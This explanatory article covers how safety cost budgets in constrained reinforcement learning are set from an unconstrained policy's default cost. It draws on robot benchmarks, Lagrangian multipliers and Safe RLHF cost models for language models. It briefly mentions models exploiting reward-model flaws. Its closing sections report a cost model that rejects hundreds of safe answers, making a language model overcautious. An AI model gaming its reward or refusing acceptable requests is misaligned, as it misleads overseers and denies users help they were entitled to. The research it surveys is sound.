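# Setting safety limits for AI training from what an unconstrained optimizer would do

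## What is a safety threshold in training?

A safety threshold in training is a limit on how much measured harm an AI system may cause while an algorithm trains it to do a task well. Engineers use these thresholds in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The actions that earn the most can include ones that damage equipment or hurt people. One common way to set the threshold is to train a system with no limit, measure the harm it does, and permit a fraction of that. The obvious objection is that the amount of harm considered acceptable then depends on what the optimizer does by default.

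*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a collection of tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. In one of them, a simulated two-legged humanoid robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but has a speed limit of 1.4149 metres per second, roughly a person's walking pace. The simulator records a cost of 1 for each time step in which the robot exceeds that limit and 0 for every other step. An episode, one attempt from start to finish, lasts at most 1,000 steps. Training should produce a robot that runs as well as it can while exceeding the speed limit in no more than 25 steps per episode on average.

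### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. The humanoid's policy is a neural network that takes readings of the robot's posture and motion as input and outputs forces for its joints. After each step, the simulator returns two separate numbers: a reward, which measures how well the task is going, and a cost, which measures harm or unsafe events.

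Chance enters into both the starting position and the actions, so two episodes under the same policy seldom give the same totals. Researchers therefore work with expected values, the averages over very many episodes. J_R(π) stands for the expected total reward of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. In full, the expected cost is

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · c_t ],

where c_t is the cost at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 (0.99 is a common choice) that makes later steps count a little less. Results tables often drop the discount and report plain sums. For the humanoid, the plain sum is easy to read: it is the number of steps the robot spent above the speed limit.

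The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. With a single cost, the problem is to

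maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget, the largest expected cost that training permits. A budget is feasible if at least one available policy can meet it. The theory predates modern neural networks. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1999 book by Eitan Altman for it and introduced an algorithm that could handle policies with thousands of parameters. The formulation has hardly changed since, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same one.

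Because the constraint applies to an average, a single episode can exceed the budget. A humanoid that stays below the speed limit in nine episodes and breaks it for 250 steps in the tenth has an average cost of 25 and meets the budget exactly. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, call this a soft constraint, in contrast with a hard one that the system must never violate. Soft constraints suit harms that add up, such as wear on a joint, but are much less suitable for preventing a fatal collision.

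### How training enforces a budget

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. One of Coursey and colleagues' algorithms, for example, deducts five points of reward for each unit of cost. But the right penalty is hard to choose. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) point out in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that a heavy penalty can keep the system from exploring enough to learn the task, while a light one can lead to hazardous results. With a fixed penalty, the designer finds out only after training how much unsafe behaviour remains. With a cost budget, the designer decides in advance how much to allow, and training has to find the penalty that keeps the system within that limit.

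The usual tool for finding it is the Lagrangian method, which takes its name from the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. The algorithm trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the multiplier, is the current price per unit of cost. After each batch of episodes it compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C(π) − d)).

Here α is a small step size. Suppose that early in training the humanoid spends 425 steps per episode above the speed limit, with a budget of 25 and α at 0.001. The excess is 400 steps, so λ rises by 0.4, and the penalty for each step above the speed limit grows by 0.4 points of reward. The next updates to the policy favour slower movement. If the average later drops to 15 steps, the robot is 10 under budget, so λ falls by 0.01 and speeding is penalized slightly less. λ never goes below zero, since a negative λ would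 reward the robot for speeding. Ideally, λ settles at the value where the policy uses exactly its budget.

The multiplier λ often fails to settle smoothly. Yu and colleagues explain the abrupt feedback by showing that, for a fixed policy, the optimal λ jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as cost exceeds the budget d. Practical algorithms change λ in small steps, but the policy is changing too, so both can oscillate and cost can swing above and below the budget. Ji and colleagues saw these swings in their experiments and reduced them with a PID controller, a control-engineering device that also responds to the error's trend and accumulated history.

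Their humanoid results show that a finished policy can end up far from the target. With a budget of 25 steps above the speed limit, a Lagrangian version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) ended at an average of 18.95, and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, a related algorithm, ended at 59.85, more than twice the budget. So d is a target for training, and developers still have to measure how safe the finished policy is.

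### The event limit and the cost budget

Somebody had to choose two numbers for the humanoid task. The event limit is 1.4149 metres per second, the speed above which a single moment counts as unsafe. The cost budget is 25 steps. The literature tends to use "threshold" for both, so they are easy to confuse.

Either number can make the other ineffective if it is set too loosely. A strict speed limit does little if the budget lets the robot break it for 900 steps out of 1,000. A budget of zero doesn't help much either if the speed limit is higher than the robot can run. Every step above the limit uses 1 unit of the budget, however large the excess, so 25 steps at 1.5 metres per second use as much of it as 25 steps at 5 metres per second.

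Some tasks limit an accumulated quantity instead of a number of events. In the walking experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the cost of each step is the robot's speed, so cost accumulates even when the robot moves slowly. Their limit of 20.14 for the humanoid is an amount of accumulated speed, so it isn't comparable to the 25, which is a count of steps.

A 2026 example shows how an event limit and a cost budget can be confused. The robots Coursey and colleagues trained included a runner modelled loosely on a cheetah and an arm that had to work around a mug of coffee without spilling it. For the cheetah, they used Safety-Gymnasium's event limit of 3.2096 metres per second and its cost budget of 25. For the arm, the cost at each step was the tilt of the mug in degrees, and they kept the budget at 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine. That reasoning supports an event limit, but a cost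 budget applies to the total over an episode, so a mug that tilts by one degree for 25 steps uses up the whole budget.

Researchers can take either the event limit or the cost budget from an unconstrained run, in which the algorithm trains on reward alone and ignores cost. According to the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, each speed limit is half the maximum speed that the robot reached after training with ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues also took half of an unconstrained PPO robot's result, but used it to set the cost budget. Ji and colleagues used a flat budget of 25 for every task in the collection, so in their humanoid task only the event limit comes from an unconstrained run.

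### When a budget makes a difference

Whether a budget has any effect depends on how it compares with two quantities, the default cost and the minimum cost. The default cost, C_u, is the expected cost of the unconstrained policy, which is the policy that results from training on reward alone. Ji and colleagues measured it for the humanoid and found that under ordinary PPO the robot exceeded the speed limit for an average of 959.76 steps per episode, which is nearly the whole episode. The minimum cost, C_min, is the lowest expected cost that any available policy can reach. For the humanoid it is practically zero, because a robot that stands still never breaks a speed limit. The robot can also reach zero while moving, since the PID version of PPO averaged 0.00 unsafe steps and still earned 73% of the unconstrained policy's reward.

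If d is below C_min, no policy can meet it. The multiplier keeps rising, or stops at whatever cap the engineers have set, and reward has very little influence on training. This cannot happen in the current humanoid task, since no budget can be lower than zero steps. It could happen if each episode began with the robot already moving at 3 metres per second, because even the most cautious policy would need time to slow down. If that took ten steps, a budget of five would be infeasible.

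If d lies between C_min and C_u, the budget binds, which means it changes what the trained policy does. The humanoid's budget of 25 binds. With it, the Lagrangian version of PPO reduced steps above the speed limit by 98% and reward by 28%. Some loss of reward is to be expected when reward comes from running and cost comes from running too fast. Coursey and colleagues describe their own speed-limit tasks as a direct trade-off between safety and reward, in which a policy that runs badly is usually safe.

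A threshold d at or above C_u has no effect on training. A humanoid with a budget of 960 steps can follow the unconstrained policy and stay within the budget. The multiplier falls to zero, and training produces the same fast robot as it would with no limit.

For the humanoid, the middle range runs from zero to almost 960 steps. A budget of 25 steps is 2.6% of the default cost, and a budget of half the default cost would be 480 steps. Both give a well-posed problem, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. The same number can be strict in one task and lenient in another. In a task where a four-legged robot pushes a box, Ji and colleagues measured a default cost of only 32.70, so a budget of 25 allows about three quarters of the cost that the unconstrained policy incurs.

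### Language models, and where the number comes from

Developers apply the same scheme to language models. The language model is the policy, a reward model scores how helpful each response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both scoring models learn from human judgments. Training then maximises the expected helpfulness score while keeping the expected harm score at or below d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives this formulation when describing Safe RLHF, an earlier method by Josef Dai and colleagues (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback).

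The multiplier has the same role here as in robotics. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) isolates its effect without further training the language model. Llama and Qwen models produced several responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost, repeating this for a range of values of the multiplier λ. When λ was below a certain value, the average harm score exceeded the limit. Higher values kept the score within the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

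These methods all take d as given. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the scheme to a small language model, describes d as a "user-specified safety threshold". Coursey and colleagues reuse the figure of 25 but say that in practice a domain expert or operator will need to set the tolerance. That person could base the number on the behaviour of an unconstrained policy, which gives a default-based threshold. Or they could use an external threshold, which does not depend on the optimizer, based on how well people perform the same task, what a regulation allows, or what people say they would accept.

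## How and why is a threshold taken from an unconstrained run?

Researchers who want a default-based threshold usually train the system twice. The first run shows how much cost the system incurs when nothing discourages it. In the second run, the system has to stay within a fraction of that amount. The procedure for a cost budget goes like this:

1. Train a policy on reward alone for a fixed number of steps, often a million.
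2. Run the finished policy for a number of episodes and average its total cost. This gives an estimate of the default cost, C_u.
3. Multiply C_u by a fraction α, commonly one half, to get the cost budget d.
4. Train a new policy on the same task under the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d, with a multiplier or some other method to enforce it.

For an event limit, researchers record a quantity such as the robot's top speed in step 2 and set the limit at a fraction of it. They must also choose how many time steps the robot may spend above that limit, and this second number doesn't have to come from the unconstrained run.

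### Fractions, margins and ranges

Multiplying by a fraction is the simplest way to turn the default cost into a budget, but there are others:

- the fraction rule, d = αC_u, permits a share of the default cost;
- the margin rule, d = C_u − m, demands an improvement of m units on the default;
- the range rule, d = C_min + α(C_u − C_min), starts from the lowest achievable cost and goes a fraction α of the way up to the default.

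The fraction rule can produce a budget that no policy can meet. For example, a robot's cost might be the energy it uses, with its electronics drawing 100 joules per episode whatever it does. If the unconstrained policy uses 180 joules, a budget of half that is 90, which is less than the electronics alone need. The range rule with α at one half gives 140. However, it requires C_min, which generally takes another training run to find, with the policy trained to minimise cost. In tasks where some policy can reach zero cost, such as the humanoid's, the two rules give the same budget and the extra run is unnecessary.

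A change of units makes no difference to the fraction rule or the range rule. If engineers switch from centimetres to millimetres, every cost and the limit grow tenfold, so the same policies remain permitted. With the margin rule, they also have to convert m. But the margin rule still works when a cost has no natural zero. For example, a cost model that scores text can give negative scores, and a fraction rule of one half would turn a default of −4 into a limit of −2, which is looser than the default.

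### Half the speed of an unconstrained robot

In their walking experiments, Zhang and colleagues applied the fraction rule to six simulated robots, with α set to one half. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, measured as |v_x| for robots that move along a line and √(v_x² + v_y²) for robots that move on a plane. The unconstrained PPO runs lasted a million steps. Zhang and colleagues then used the budget to constrain their own algorithm, FOCOPS, which computes the best small change to the policy that stays within the budget and then adjusts the neural network to approximate that change.

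The budgets are accumulated speeds, which can be converted to averages. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights of a thousand steps add up to about 100, so the cheetah's budget of 151.99 corresponds to an average of about 1.5 metres per second. A robot can go faster than that for a while and still stay within the budget by slowing down later.

Safety-Gymnasium also takes its event limits from PPO runs of a million steps, setting each limit at half of the robot's top speed. A robot that exceeds such a limit can't make up for it by slowing down later. For most of the robots, the speed includes all horizontal movement. For the swimmer, only forward speed counts, because it propels itself by swinging from side to side.

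| Robot | Cost budget, Zhang and colleagues | Cost FOCOPS reached | Share of unconstrained reward kept | Speed limit, Safety-Gymnasium (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 102.75 | 83% | 2.6222 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 152.36 | 42% | 3.2096 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 81.84 | 101% | 0.7402 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 18.63 | 87% | 1.4149 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 25.29 | 37% | 0.2282 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 81.27 | 87% | 2.3415 |

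The reward shares come from separate runs in which Zhang and colleagues varied the settings of FOCOPS. In those runs the robots' costs averaged 51% of the default, so the budget limited them as intended. The robots kept 73% of the unconstrained reward on average, but this varied widely between robots. The hopper lost no reward by going half as fast, while the swimmer lost almost two thirds.

The reward functions probably explain this. In the standard versions of these tasks, the ant, hopper, humanoid and walker earn a fixed reward for every step in which they haven't fallen over, plus a reward for moving forward. The cheetah and the swimmer earn nothing for staying upright, so their reward comes almost entirely from speed, and halving their speed removes roughly half of it or more. A threshold of half the unconstrained speed therefore reduces reward by very different proportions for different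 robots.

The theory behind FOCOPS requires the starting policy to meet the budget, but the swimmer's did not. The penalty on cost rose until the swimmer's cost fell to 25.29, which is still 3% over budget.

Zhang and colleagues also trained FOCOPS with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the default cost and found that it could meet all three. They ran this sweep to test the algorithm and did not claim that any of the three speeds was safe. For a second group of tasks, in which a robot earns reward by moving around a circle and incurs cost by leaving a safe strip, they set a flat budget of 50 instead of a fraction of the default cost.

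### Half the cost of an agent that ignores obstacles

Two papers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory applied the rule to collisions and other hazards. Both used Safety Gym, an older collection of tasks from OpenAI in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles.

Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set each budget to half the cost of a TRPO agent fully trained without regard to cost. They didn't need to train that agent, because Safety Gym's developers had already published its results. They wanted a target that would require safer behavior without making the task impossible. All the algorithms they compared could reach the target on these tasks. In the runs they show, reward climbs steeply while the penalty is small, dips as the penalty grows,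 and recovers once the penalty has settled.

*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (Markowitz and Staley, 2023) also set the cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The paper compared three ways of updating a policy: PPO, TRPO and a modified PPO. It combined each with the same method for learning the penalty and trained two kinds of robot on three tasks. All three methods reached the target cost at about the same pace, so the main difference between them was reward. That made them easier to rank, which is hard to do when one algorithm earns more reward and another causes less harm.

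### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

The 50% rule is still in use, partly because it is built into a benchmark. Anyone who trains a robot on Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, as Coursey and colleagues did with the cheetah in 2026, adopts speed limits derived from an unconstrained PPO run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) used the cheetah, walker and humanoid tasks from the same collection. Its cost budget of 5 per episode was much stricter than the 25 that Ji and colleagues had used, but it still counts steps above a speed limit.

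Other recent budgets come from trial and judgment. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) present *HASARD*, a set of tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, in which the system receives only what a player would see. They set the default budgets empirically, aiming for a substantial challenge that left some margin for error. They also trained ordinary PPO on every task to show how much reward and cost a policy can accumulate when it ignores safety.

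We can estimate how strict those budgets were from their results, because the most reliable constrained method, a version of PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, kept costs close to the budget. In a task about collecting weapons without exceeding a carrying capacity, its average cost at the easiest level was 49.79, or 46% of unconstrained PPO's 109.30. In a task about collecting health items and avoiding poisonous ones, it was 4.90, or 9% of PPO's 52.44. A flat 50% limit on the second task would have permitted about five times as much poison. So budgets that the same team considered a fair challenge can be very different fractions of the default.

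Li and colleagues write that they scale their budgets with task difficulty. The budget is 5 for running robots, 20 for reaching a goal among obstacles, 35 for pushing a box, and 40 for finding and pressing the right button. They give no formula that ties these numbers to an unconstrained policy.

### Scores relative to an unconstrained agent

Researchers also divide a trained agent's results by those of an unconstrained agent. For example, if FOCOPS earned x and unconstrained PPO earned y, Zhang and colleagues reported x/y as the reward share in the table above. The benchmarks Safety Gym and GUARD also report scores relative to an unconstrained agent. This makes results from different tasks easier to average and compare, but the division happens after training and doesn't set a limit on the agent's behavior. A policy trained under a budget set by a safety regulator could still have a relative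 cost of 0.3, even though that ratio had no effect on how it behaves.

### The case for using the default

The simplest argument for basing a threshold on an unconstrained run is that cost units are arbitrary. There is no reason to expect the same number to be equally strict for speeding robots and tilting mugs. A limit of half the unconstrained run's cost at least means the same thing arithmetically in every task.

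Robots also differ in how fast they can move. Safety-Gymnasium's present limits imply that, unconstrained, the swimmer reaches at most 0.46 metres per second and the cheetah 6.4. A single limit of 1 metre per second would never have affected the swimmer, but would have kept the cheetah below 16% of its top speed. Setting each limit at half the robot's own maximum avoids both problems.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest how much a strict limit can hurt on harder tasks. In a box-pushing task, PPO with a multiplier, which had access to the true cost, reached a return of 4.77 at a cost of 36.17. RLSF, which has to learn what counts as unsafe from people's feedback, reached a return of only 1.07 at a cost of 20.05. In the button task, PPO with a multiplier reached a return of 8.96 at a cost of 38.25, while RLSF reached −2.01 at a cost of 4.26. Li and colleagues think RLSF overestimated the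 danger and became too cautious. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness, since a poor estimate of cost can also make learning harder in other ways. Still, a robot pushing a box past obstacles will probably touch a few of them, so a limit that suits an easier task may leave it able to do very little.

A budget also has to fall between C_min and C_u for a test to separate good safe algorithms from bad ones. The humanoid's half-speed budget, for instance, made the task hard enough to separate FOCOPS from a Lagrangian version of PPO. Zhang and colleagues found that the two ended with almost the same cost, 18.63 and 18.89, but FOCOPS earned a reward of 4,529.7 and the Lagrangian version only 471.3.

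A limit of half the default is always below the default if the default is positive, so it is convenient for someone who knows little else about a task and has to run the unconstrained agent anyway for comparison. It is less certain to be above C_min, as the energy example shows. It also doesn't make tasks equally difficult, since the hopper and the swimmer had limits set at the same fraction and the limit barely affected one of them. These arguments are about designing a good experiment, which is also the reason Markowitz and colleagues gave for their choice.

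### The reward-versus-budget curve

How much a given budget sacrifices depends on a curve that the default cost alone does not reveal. Suppose a researcher could find the best possible policy for every budget and plot its reward:

R*(d) = max { J_R(π) : J_C(π) ≤ d }.

The curve starts at C_min and levels off at C_u. It never falls in between, because a policy that meets a tight budget also meets a looser one. For the humanoid, the zero-cost policy of Ji and colleagues puts the left end of the curve at 73% or more of the unconstrained reward, so raising the budget from 0 to 960 steps can add at most 27% of that reward.

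Between C_min and C_u the curve is either straight or flattens as it rises, so an extra unit of budget never adds more reward than the unit before it. This is because a system can mix policies. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between policies A and B, its expected cost and reward are both halfway between those of A and B. The best policy for that halfway budget must do at least as well as the coin toss, so the curve can't fall below the straight line between any two of its points.

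The multiplier λ is the slope of this curve at the chosen budget. Training under a multiplier maximises J_R(π) − λJ_C(π). Once λ has settled at the right value, the best policy uses its whole budget d, and no other policy scores higher on that combined measure. Now compare it with any policy whose cost is d′. If that policy earned more than λ(d′ − d) in extra reward, it would have the higher combined score, which contradicts the assumption. So for every other budget d′,

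R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ. It touches the curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, so it is the tangent. (If the curve has a corner at d, several such lines fit, and λ can be the slope of any of them.)

λ is therefore the reward that one more unit of permitted cost would bring. Close to C_min the slope can be very steep, so a small loosening of the budget may bring back a lot of reward. Two tasks can have the same C_u and the same budget but different slopes, which is why setting the budget at a fixed fraction of C_u reduces one robot's reward by 63% and doesn't reduce another's at all.

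### A drone and a thermostat

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, studied two problems small enough for them to compute points on this curve. In one of them, a simulated drone has to rise to one metre while random forces push it around. Before each flight, a program observes the drone's starting state and payload and picks one of six ready-made controllers. Faster controllers follow the target more closely but overshoot it more. The loss, which the program tries to minimise, is the tracking error, and the cost is the overshoot in centimetres.

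If the program always picks the controller with the smallest expected overshoot, the average overshoot is about 0.44 cm (C_min). If it ignores overshoot and always picks the controller with the smallest loss, the average is about 2.0 cm (C_u). Pandit and colleagues chose a budget of 1.75 cm, which is 87.5% of C_u, though they don't use that percentage as a rule. They note that the budget lies between 0.44 and 2.0 cm, where a limit is both feasible and binding. They also repeated the experiment with budgets of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 cm to check that their conclusions didn't depend on the choice.

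In the other problem, the program receives a weather forecast each day and picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building. The loss is energy use, and the cost is discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours outside the band from 21 to 25.5 °C. Two hours at one degree too cold, for example, add two kelvin-hours. The minimum cost is about 0.01 per day and the default is 34.9. The chosen budget is 10, or 29% of the default.

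Both programs minimise a loss, so the curve is upside down. Tightening the budget by one unit raises the lowest achievable loss by λ.

| Problem in Pandit and colleagues | Budget | Share of default | Lowest achievable loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2.0 cm | about 100% | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| Drone | 1.75 cm | 87.5% | 0.1245 | 1.16 |
| Drone | 0.5 cm | 25% | 0.292 | 6.04 |
| Building | 30 K·h | 86% | 0.055 | 0.10 |
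| Building | 10 K·h | 29% | 0.099 | 0.31 |
| Building | 2 K·h | 6% | 0.127 | 0.34 |

The values of λ apply to a rescaled cost. For the drone, one unit is about 20 cm, so tightening the budget by a millimetre adds about 0.006 to the loss at 1.75 cm and about 0.03, or five times as much, at 0.5 cm. The loss therefore rises slowly over the first quarter of a centimetre below the default and much faster near C_min. The building's curve is much straighter. Its slope hardly changes between 10 and 2 kelvin-hours, so someone who accepts the added loss per kelvin-hour at 10 can tighten to 2 at nearly the same rate.

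The drone example also shows how much a budget can depend on the rule used to compute it. With α at one half, the fraction rule gives 1.0 cm and the range rule gives 1.22 cm. With α at one fifth, the range rule gives 0.75 cm, while the fraction rule gives 0.40 cm, which none of the controllers can achieve, even in combination. The strictest level in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, a quarter of the default, would be 0.5 cm here. Pandit and colleagues describe that budget as nearly infeasible, and their program took longer to approach it than to approach the looser budgets. For the building, C_min is practically zero, so the two rules give practically the same budget.

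One side experiment tested the meaning of the slope by capping the multiplier at 0.1, less than either problem needed. The building's discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times its budget, and the drone's overshoot stayed near 2.0 cm. Both values are close to the points in the table where the slope is about 0.1. With the multiplier held at 0.1, the program reduced discomfort or overshoot only as long as each unit of reduction added less than 0.1 to the loss.

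Pandit and colleagues could compute these numbers because their program only chooses among existing controllers. With 600 possible starting states and six controllers, the best choice under a budget is the solution to a finite linear program, which standard software solves exactly. This method doesn't work for a robot that learns its own movements. Each point on its curve takes a full training run, usually several because chance affects the result, and an imperfect algorithm may end up some way below the true curve. Zhang and colleagues tested three budgets on six robots with ten random seeds each, so they needed 180 training runs to get three rough points per robot. Measuring C_u takes one run, or a handful with different seeds, and most researchers have already done it before they choose a budget.

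## How are limits for language models tied to the model being trained?

For a robot, researchers have to train an unconstrained policy before they can measure its default cost. Safety training for a language model starts from a model that can already answer questions, so developers can measure its default cost from the outset by sampling responses, scoring them with a cost model and averaging the scores. This takes little compute, which is probably one reason researchers often set limits for language models relative to the starting model.

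### Which model is the default?

At least three models could count as the default, and they can differ a lot in how harmful they are:

- The reference model, π_ref, is the one that training starts from. It has usually learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. C_ref stands for its expected cost.
- The helpfulness-only model is what the same training produces when it ignores cost. It corresponds to a robot's unconstrained policy, so its expected cost is C_u.
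- The previous release is the model that people already use. It may have had safety training of its own.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, trained a model for helpfulness and then trained the result again for safety. They compared every version with the reference model, Alpaca-7B, although they could have used the helpfulness-only model from the first step as the baseline. They used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

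C_u and C_ref are not independent. Training for helpfulness normally maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the helpfulness score of response y to prompt x. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It keeps the language fluent and discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

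π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its helpfulness, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A large β keeps these factors close to 1, so the helpfulness-only model stays close to the reference model and C_u stays close to C_ref. Engineers choose β mainly to keep the text good, but the choice also changes the default cost.

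With a cost constraint, the exponent becomes (r − λc)/β, where c is the cost of the response. Raising the multiplier λ makes harmful responses less likely. Responses that the reference model would never give still have zero probability, so the reference model also affects how low the cost can go.

### Requiring an improvement on the reference model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the trained model to beat the reference model's expected safety score by a margin b. If g is a safety score, with higher values for safer responses, the constraint is

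E_π[g] − E_ref[g] ≥ b.

A cost is a safety score with the sign reversed, so we can substitute g = −c:

C_ref − J_C(π) ≥ b, which rearranges to J_C(π) ≤ C_ref − b.

This is an ordinary cost budget with d = C_ref − b. It is also the margin rule from the previous section, with C_ref in place of C_u. A developer who already has an absolute limit d can compute the corresponding margin, b = C_ref − d.

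For example, if the reference model has an average cost of 1.5 and the margin is 2, the budget is −0.5. An absolute limit of 0 for the same model requires an improvement of 1.5. But if the reference model's average is −1, a limit of 0 implies a margin of −1, so the trained model may be one unit more harmful than the reference model. A positive margin rules this out, which is one reason Huang and colleagues give for preferring margins.

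The margin b is how far the trained model's harm score must fall below the reference model's score, C_ref. The margin is feasible if b is at most C_ref − C_min, where C_min is the lowest achievable score. It binds if b is greater than C_ref − C_u, where C_u is the score after helpfulness training with no limit on harm. If helpfulness training makes the model more harmful, C_u is above C_ref and even a margin of zero binds. A zero margin requires only that the model not become more harmful, but it still changes what the model learns.

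Huang and colleagues also found that they can estimate the right multiplier λ from scored samples before training anything, because the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. In one illustration, they used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then train the language model once, on helpfulness plus λ times safety. They can reuse the same scores for other margins b, so comparing ten values takes ten small calculations instead of ten training runs.

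### Why comparisons don't give a zero point

The algebra makes margins and absolute limits look interchangeable. In practice they differ because of how cost models learn. People find it easier to say which of two responses is more harmful than to put a number on either of them, so many cost models learn from comparisons. The standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A is judged more harmful than B) = σ(c(x, A) − c(x, B)),

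where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 88%. It gives the same 88% if A scores −4 and B scores −6. Only the difference matters, so no number of comparisons can reveal which pair of scores is right.

The unknown constant in a cost model's scores can differ for each prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The model could add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 20 from the score of every response to another, and it would still predict all the comparisons equally well. The scores therefore depend partly on incidental details of training, and an average of −3 might describe a very safe model or a dangerous one.

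Huang and colleagues point out that margins avoid this problem. Suppose we add an arbitrary amount f(x) to the cost of every response to prompt x. The margin becomes

(C_ref + E[f]) − (J_C(π) + E[f]) = C_ref − J_C(π),

so it doesn't change, provided that both models answer the same prompts. An absolute limit stays at d while every average cost moves by E[f], so the same limit could become idle or impossible. The fraction rule fails too, as it does for any cost without a natural zero. The range rule still works, since it starts from C_min and C_min moves with everything else.

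Comparisons do fix the size of a unit. If two responses to a prompt differ by one unit, people should judge the higher-scoring one more harmful 73% of the time, so a margin has some meaning even without a zero. But the margin is still a difference between averages, and Li and colleagues warn that models trained on comparisons can underestimate average cost when a few cases are very costly.

### Adding a zero with safe and unsafe labels

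Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted an absolute limit in *Safe RLHF*, so they had annotators label each response safe or unsafe as well as rank the responses. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, violence and financial crime.

They then trained the cost model on both kinds of data. Each label works as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose score is fixed at 0. An unsafe response is more harmful than the borderline one, so it should score above 0, while a safe response should score below 0. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the formula only uses its score.

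In an ablation, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on comparisons alone, without safety labels. It predicted 69.5% of the comparisons correctly but only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than chance. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped, so no cutoff could separate them. The cost model from the same round of training that did use the labels predicted 74.5% of comparisons and 95.6% of labels.

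The zero in Safe RLHF is an event limit, the score above which a single response counts as unsafe. It comes from the annotators' guidelines, not from any language model. Dai and colleagues initially wanted every response to score 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable offset from zero. This means a response at −6 can cancel out one at +6. Even so, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that human reviewers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds of training.

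*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that mixing comparisons with labels can make a score of zero an unreliable boundary between safe and unsafe responses. With k responses to a prompt, there are k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Five responses give five labels and ten comparisons, and the imbalance grows with k. If the comparisons outweigh the labels, a safe response could get a positive score, which marks it as unsafe, merely because the other responses were even safer.

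The counting argument doesn't quite fit Dai and colleagues' published formula. Their training loss is an average over pairs of responses, and each pair contributes one comparison and two labels. With k responses to a prompt, each label therefore counts k − 1 times, and label terms outnumber comparison terms by two to one whatever k is. Suppose all the responses are safe but the highest score has risen above 0. In each pair containing that response, the comparison pushes its score up with a force of at most ½, while the label pushes it down with a force of more than ½, so the score falls. If each label counted only once, four comparisons could easily outweigh it.

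This holds for a model that can set every score freely. A real cost model has to generalise to new text, and the evidence against Safe RLHF's zero threshold is much stronger in that case. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* scored 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF language model with two cost models. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 as safe. A replacement trained on labels alone accepted 786, and human experts agreed with it on 714 of these. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have rejected at least 620 responses that the experts considered safe. One rejected answer advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith. The paper attributes the rejections to sensitivity to alarming words, which seems a more likely explanation than the number of comparisons.

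An error like this makes the limit stricter than intended, so a language model that has to keep its average cost below 0 will avoid answers that people would have accepted. The replacement cost model was a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned on 2,500 labelled responses. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, in effect the probability that a response is unsafe. This scale has a natural zero, so a budget of half the default cost would have a clear meaning again.

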